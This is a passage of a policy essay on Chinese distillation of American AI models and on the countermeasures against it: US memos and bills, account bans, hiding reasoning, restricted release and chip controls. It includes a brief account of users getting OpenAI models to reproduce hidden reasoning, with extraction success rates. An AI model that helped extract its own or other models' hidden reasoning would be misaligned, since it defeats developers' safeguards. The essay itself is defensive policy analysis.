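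Those two companies also used more computing for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could simply copy what worked, they wouldn't need to experiment so much. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits Moonshot with developing its own methods for running swarms of agents, and expects an end to distillation to "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". That seems the safest reading because, as SCSP notes, benchmark scores alone can't distinguish copied from home-grown progress.

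### Washington's response

Most countermeasures aim to lower *k*. On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", meaning large-scale copying without the developer's permission. The administration promised to tell American companies what it knew about these copying campaigns, help them coordinate their defences, and consider ways to hold the copiers accountable. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls this the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

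The memo imposed no penalties. Three months later, Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Fable 5 had been on sale for five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, so any copying of the public model must have come late in K3's training. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to anyone on that list.

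Congress has moved slowly too. In April, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would give the government 180 days to identify who is behind the copying campaigns, require a public list of their names, and allow the president to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours leaving sanctions optional, so that the government can offer to withhold them if the copying stops. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. A separate bipartisan bill from October would produce federal guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

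Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* warns that the strictest sanctions could cause legal trouble for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It also acknowledges that China could retaliate against sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals.

### What the companies do

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Resellers get round this with networks of fraudulent accounts, and they replaced banned accounts within hours. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used about 24,000 accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a distiller lost very little when one account was banned. OpenAI now bans whole networks together, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to the Chinese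 technology outlet 新智元.

Both companies have also tried to make each answer less useful to a student model, mainly by hiding their models' reasoning and showing customers a summary instead. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports that student models trained on a strong teacher's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than versions of the same model trained on a summary of it.

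Hiding a model's reasoning is not enough to protect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how, starting in early July, a group of users got the company's models to reproduce their hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption. OpenAI now discards the hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and it scans the instructions that models send to software tools for reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

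Anthropic made similar changes, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data by October. By then, the company had also accused Z.ai, which it called Zhipu, of distilling American models' hacking skills.

These figures measure how much data distillers get, but a cut in data may reduce what their student models learn by much less. A 90% cut to the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would still have left almost 2.9 million exchanges, more than three times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. A 99% cut would have left 288,000, enough to teach a narrow skill but probably too few to cover everything a general model has to do. Distillers can also choose their questions more carefully when answers are scarce.

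So far, the defences have not visibly widened the gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the backward lag of open-weight releases on an index designed to track progress over time. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because time had passed.

However, K3.1 Pro is a poor test of the newest defences. If training took three months, Moonshot would have started it by early August, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their strongest measures. Models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test.

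Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, so chips alone don't determine how closely a developer can follow. Ergo could be further behind than Moonshot because Moonshot distils its rivals' models and Amazon doesn't, or because Moonshot is better at training models.

### Keeping the model back

Restricted release goes further, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a first group of partners under Project Glasswing, then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Outputs could leak through any of these partners, so each addition increases the risk, though partners are much easier to watch than anonymous customers.

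This didn't stop OpenAI from matching the first version's hacking skills, but it may have delayed Chinese developers. In October, Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag for open-weight models at hacking than the UK institute had in July, but the two used different methods, so the lag may not have grown.

Companies with huge computing bills can't give up the income from every new model, so restricted release is more likely to limit access to a few dangerous capabilities for a while than to keep all frontier models closed.

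### Chip controls

Export controls on chips mainly lower *h*, because they limit how much research a follower can do for itself. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so the same budget buys 62.5% as much. If research speed rises with the square root of computing, as in Cotra's formula, home-grown progress falls by about a fifth. An *h* of 6 would have been 7.6 without the controls, and the settled gap would have been 6.4 points instead of 8. On these assumptions, the controls add about six weeks to the lag.

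Chip restrictions would matter more if AI did most of the research. They may also lower *k*. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so a shortage of chips limits copying too.

But the controls don't fully block access. In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier for Chinese buyers to get approval for Nvidia's H200 chips. A month later, a senior official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Just Security says that Chinese developers have carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia, and that some companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being blacklisted. Brookings also lists limited capital, alongside export controls, as a constraint on Chinese start-ups.

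### More to fear and less to see

If closing access works, the gap grows. In the last row of the table, it doubles to 16 points, or nearly 14 months at the frontier's current speed. Rivals then have more reason to worry about what the leader might do with its advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might put more money and chips into its own research, which would raise *h*, or try harder to steal models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning about sabotage also becomes more relevant as a lead grows.

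China is unlikely to see the measures as purely defensive. An analysis from Fudan University treats the April memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese progress. In Jervis's terms, the follower can't easily tell whether the leader is protecting its work so that it can slow down or trying to gain a permanent lead.

Closed access can also hide the leader's progress, which makes it easier to break a mutual slowdown unnoticed, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests. Hiding a model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to read this reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

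A developer can protect a model from being copied and still reveal how capable it is, because test results show roughly what the model can do without providing the detailed outputs a rival needs to copy it. For example, the UK institute's published scores for Mythos Preview let Chinese developers see the lead without giving them the outputs needed to distil the model.

The separation breaks down when evidence of progress is also useful to a competitor. For example, a rival government would have to take much of METR's report on Anthropic on trust because the company redacted parts of it. That government could see more in confidence, but the two sides would first have to agree on who checks the evidence.

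### Buying time

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a leader with a longer lead can slow down and still stay ahead. Hansen argues that curbing distillation would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic expects safety talks with China to have the best chance if the United States has defended its lead in computing.

The model gives this argument some support. With *k* at 1, the leader has to gain 14 points a year to stay 8 points ahead. If *k* falls to 0.5, it needs to gain only 10, so it could slow by more than a quarter indefinitely and keep the same lead. The next table assumes that the leader stops completely.

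| Follower | Gap when the leader stops | Time until the follower draws level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholly home-grown (*h* = 14) | 8 | 7 months |
| Copies freely (*h* = 6, *k* = 1) | 8 | 10 months |
| Access closed at the moment of the stop (*k* = 0.5) | 8 | 12 months |
| Access closed years before (*k* = 0.5) | 16 | 20 months |

Closing access at the last moment widens the gap by only two months, because the follower does much of the remaining work itself, whereas closing it years earlier widens the gap by ten months. Defences against distillation therefore work slowly, and in the meantime rivals have more to fear as the gap grows.

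Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down mainly because it has about nine times as much computing power as China. By the figures above, a leading American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security. But Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil the models or steal their parameters and research secrets. In that case, a slowdown would also give the labs time to improve their security. The argument is weaker if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, an objection Parrack discusses.

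For a longer lead to improve safety, the leader also has to use the extra time for safety work. President Trump cited America's large lead over China as a reason not to slow down, and a company could use a longer lead to make more money instead.

Closing off access also doesn't protect an American company from its American rivals, which do their own research and have plenty of chips. If the leader slowed to 8 points a year while a rival kept gaining 14, a 2-point lead would be gone in four months, even with perfect defences against distillation.
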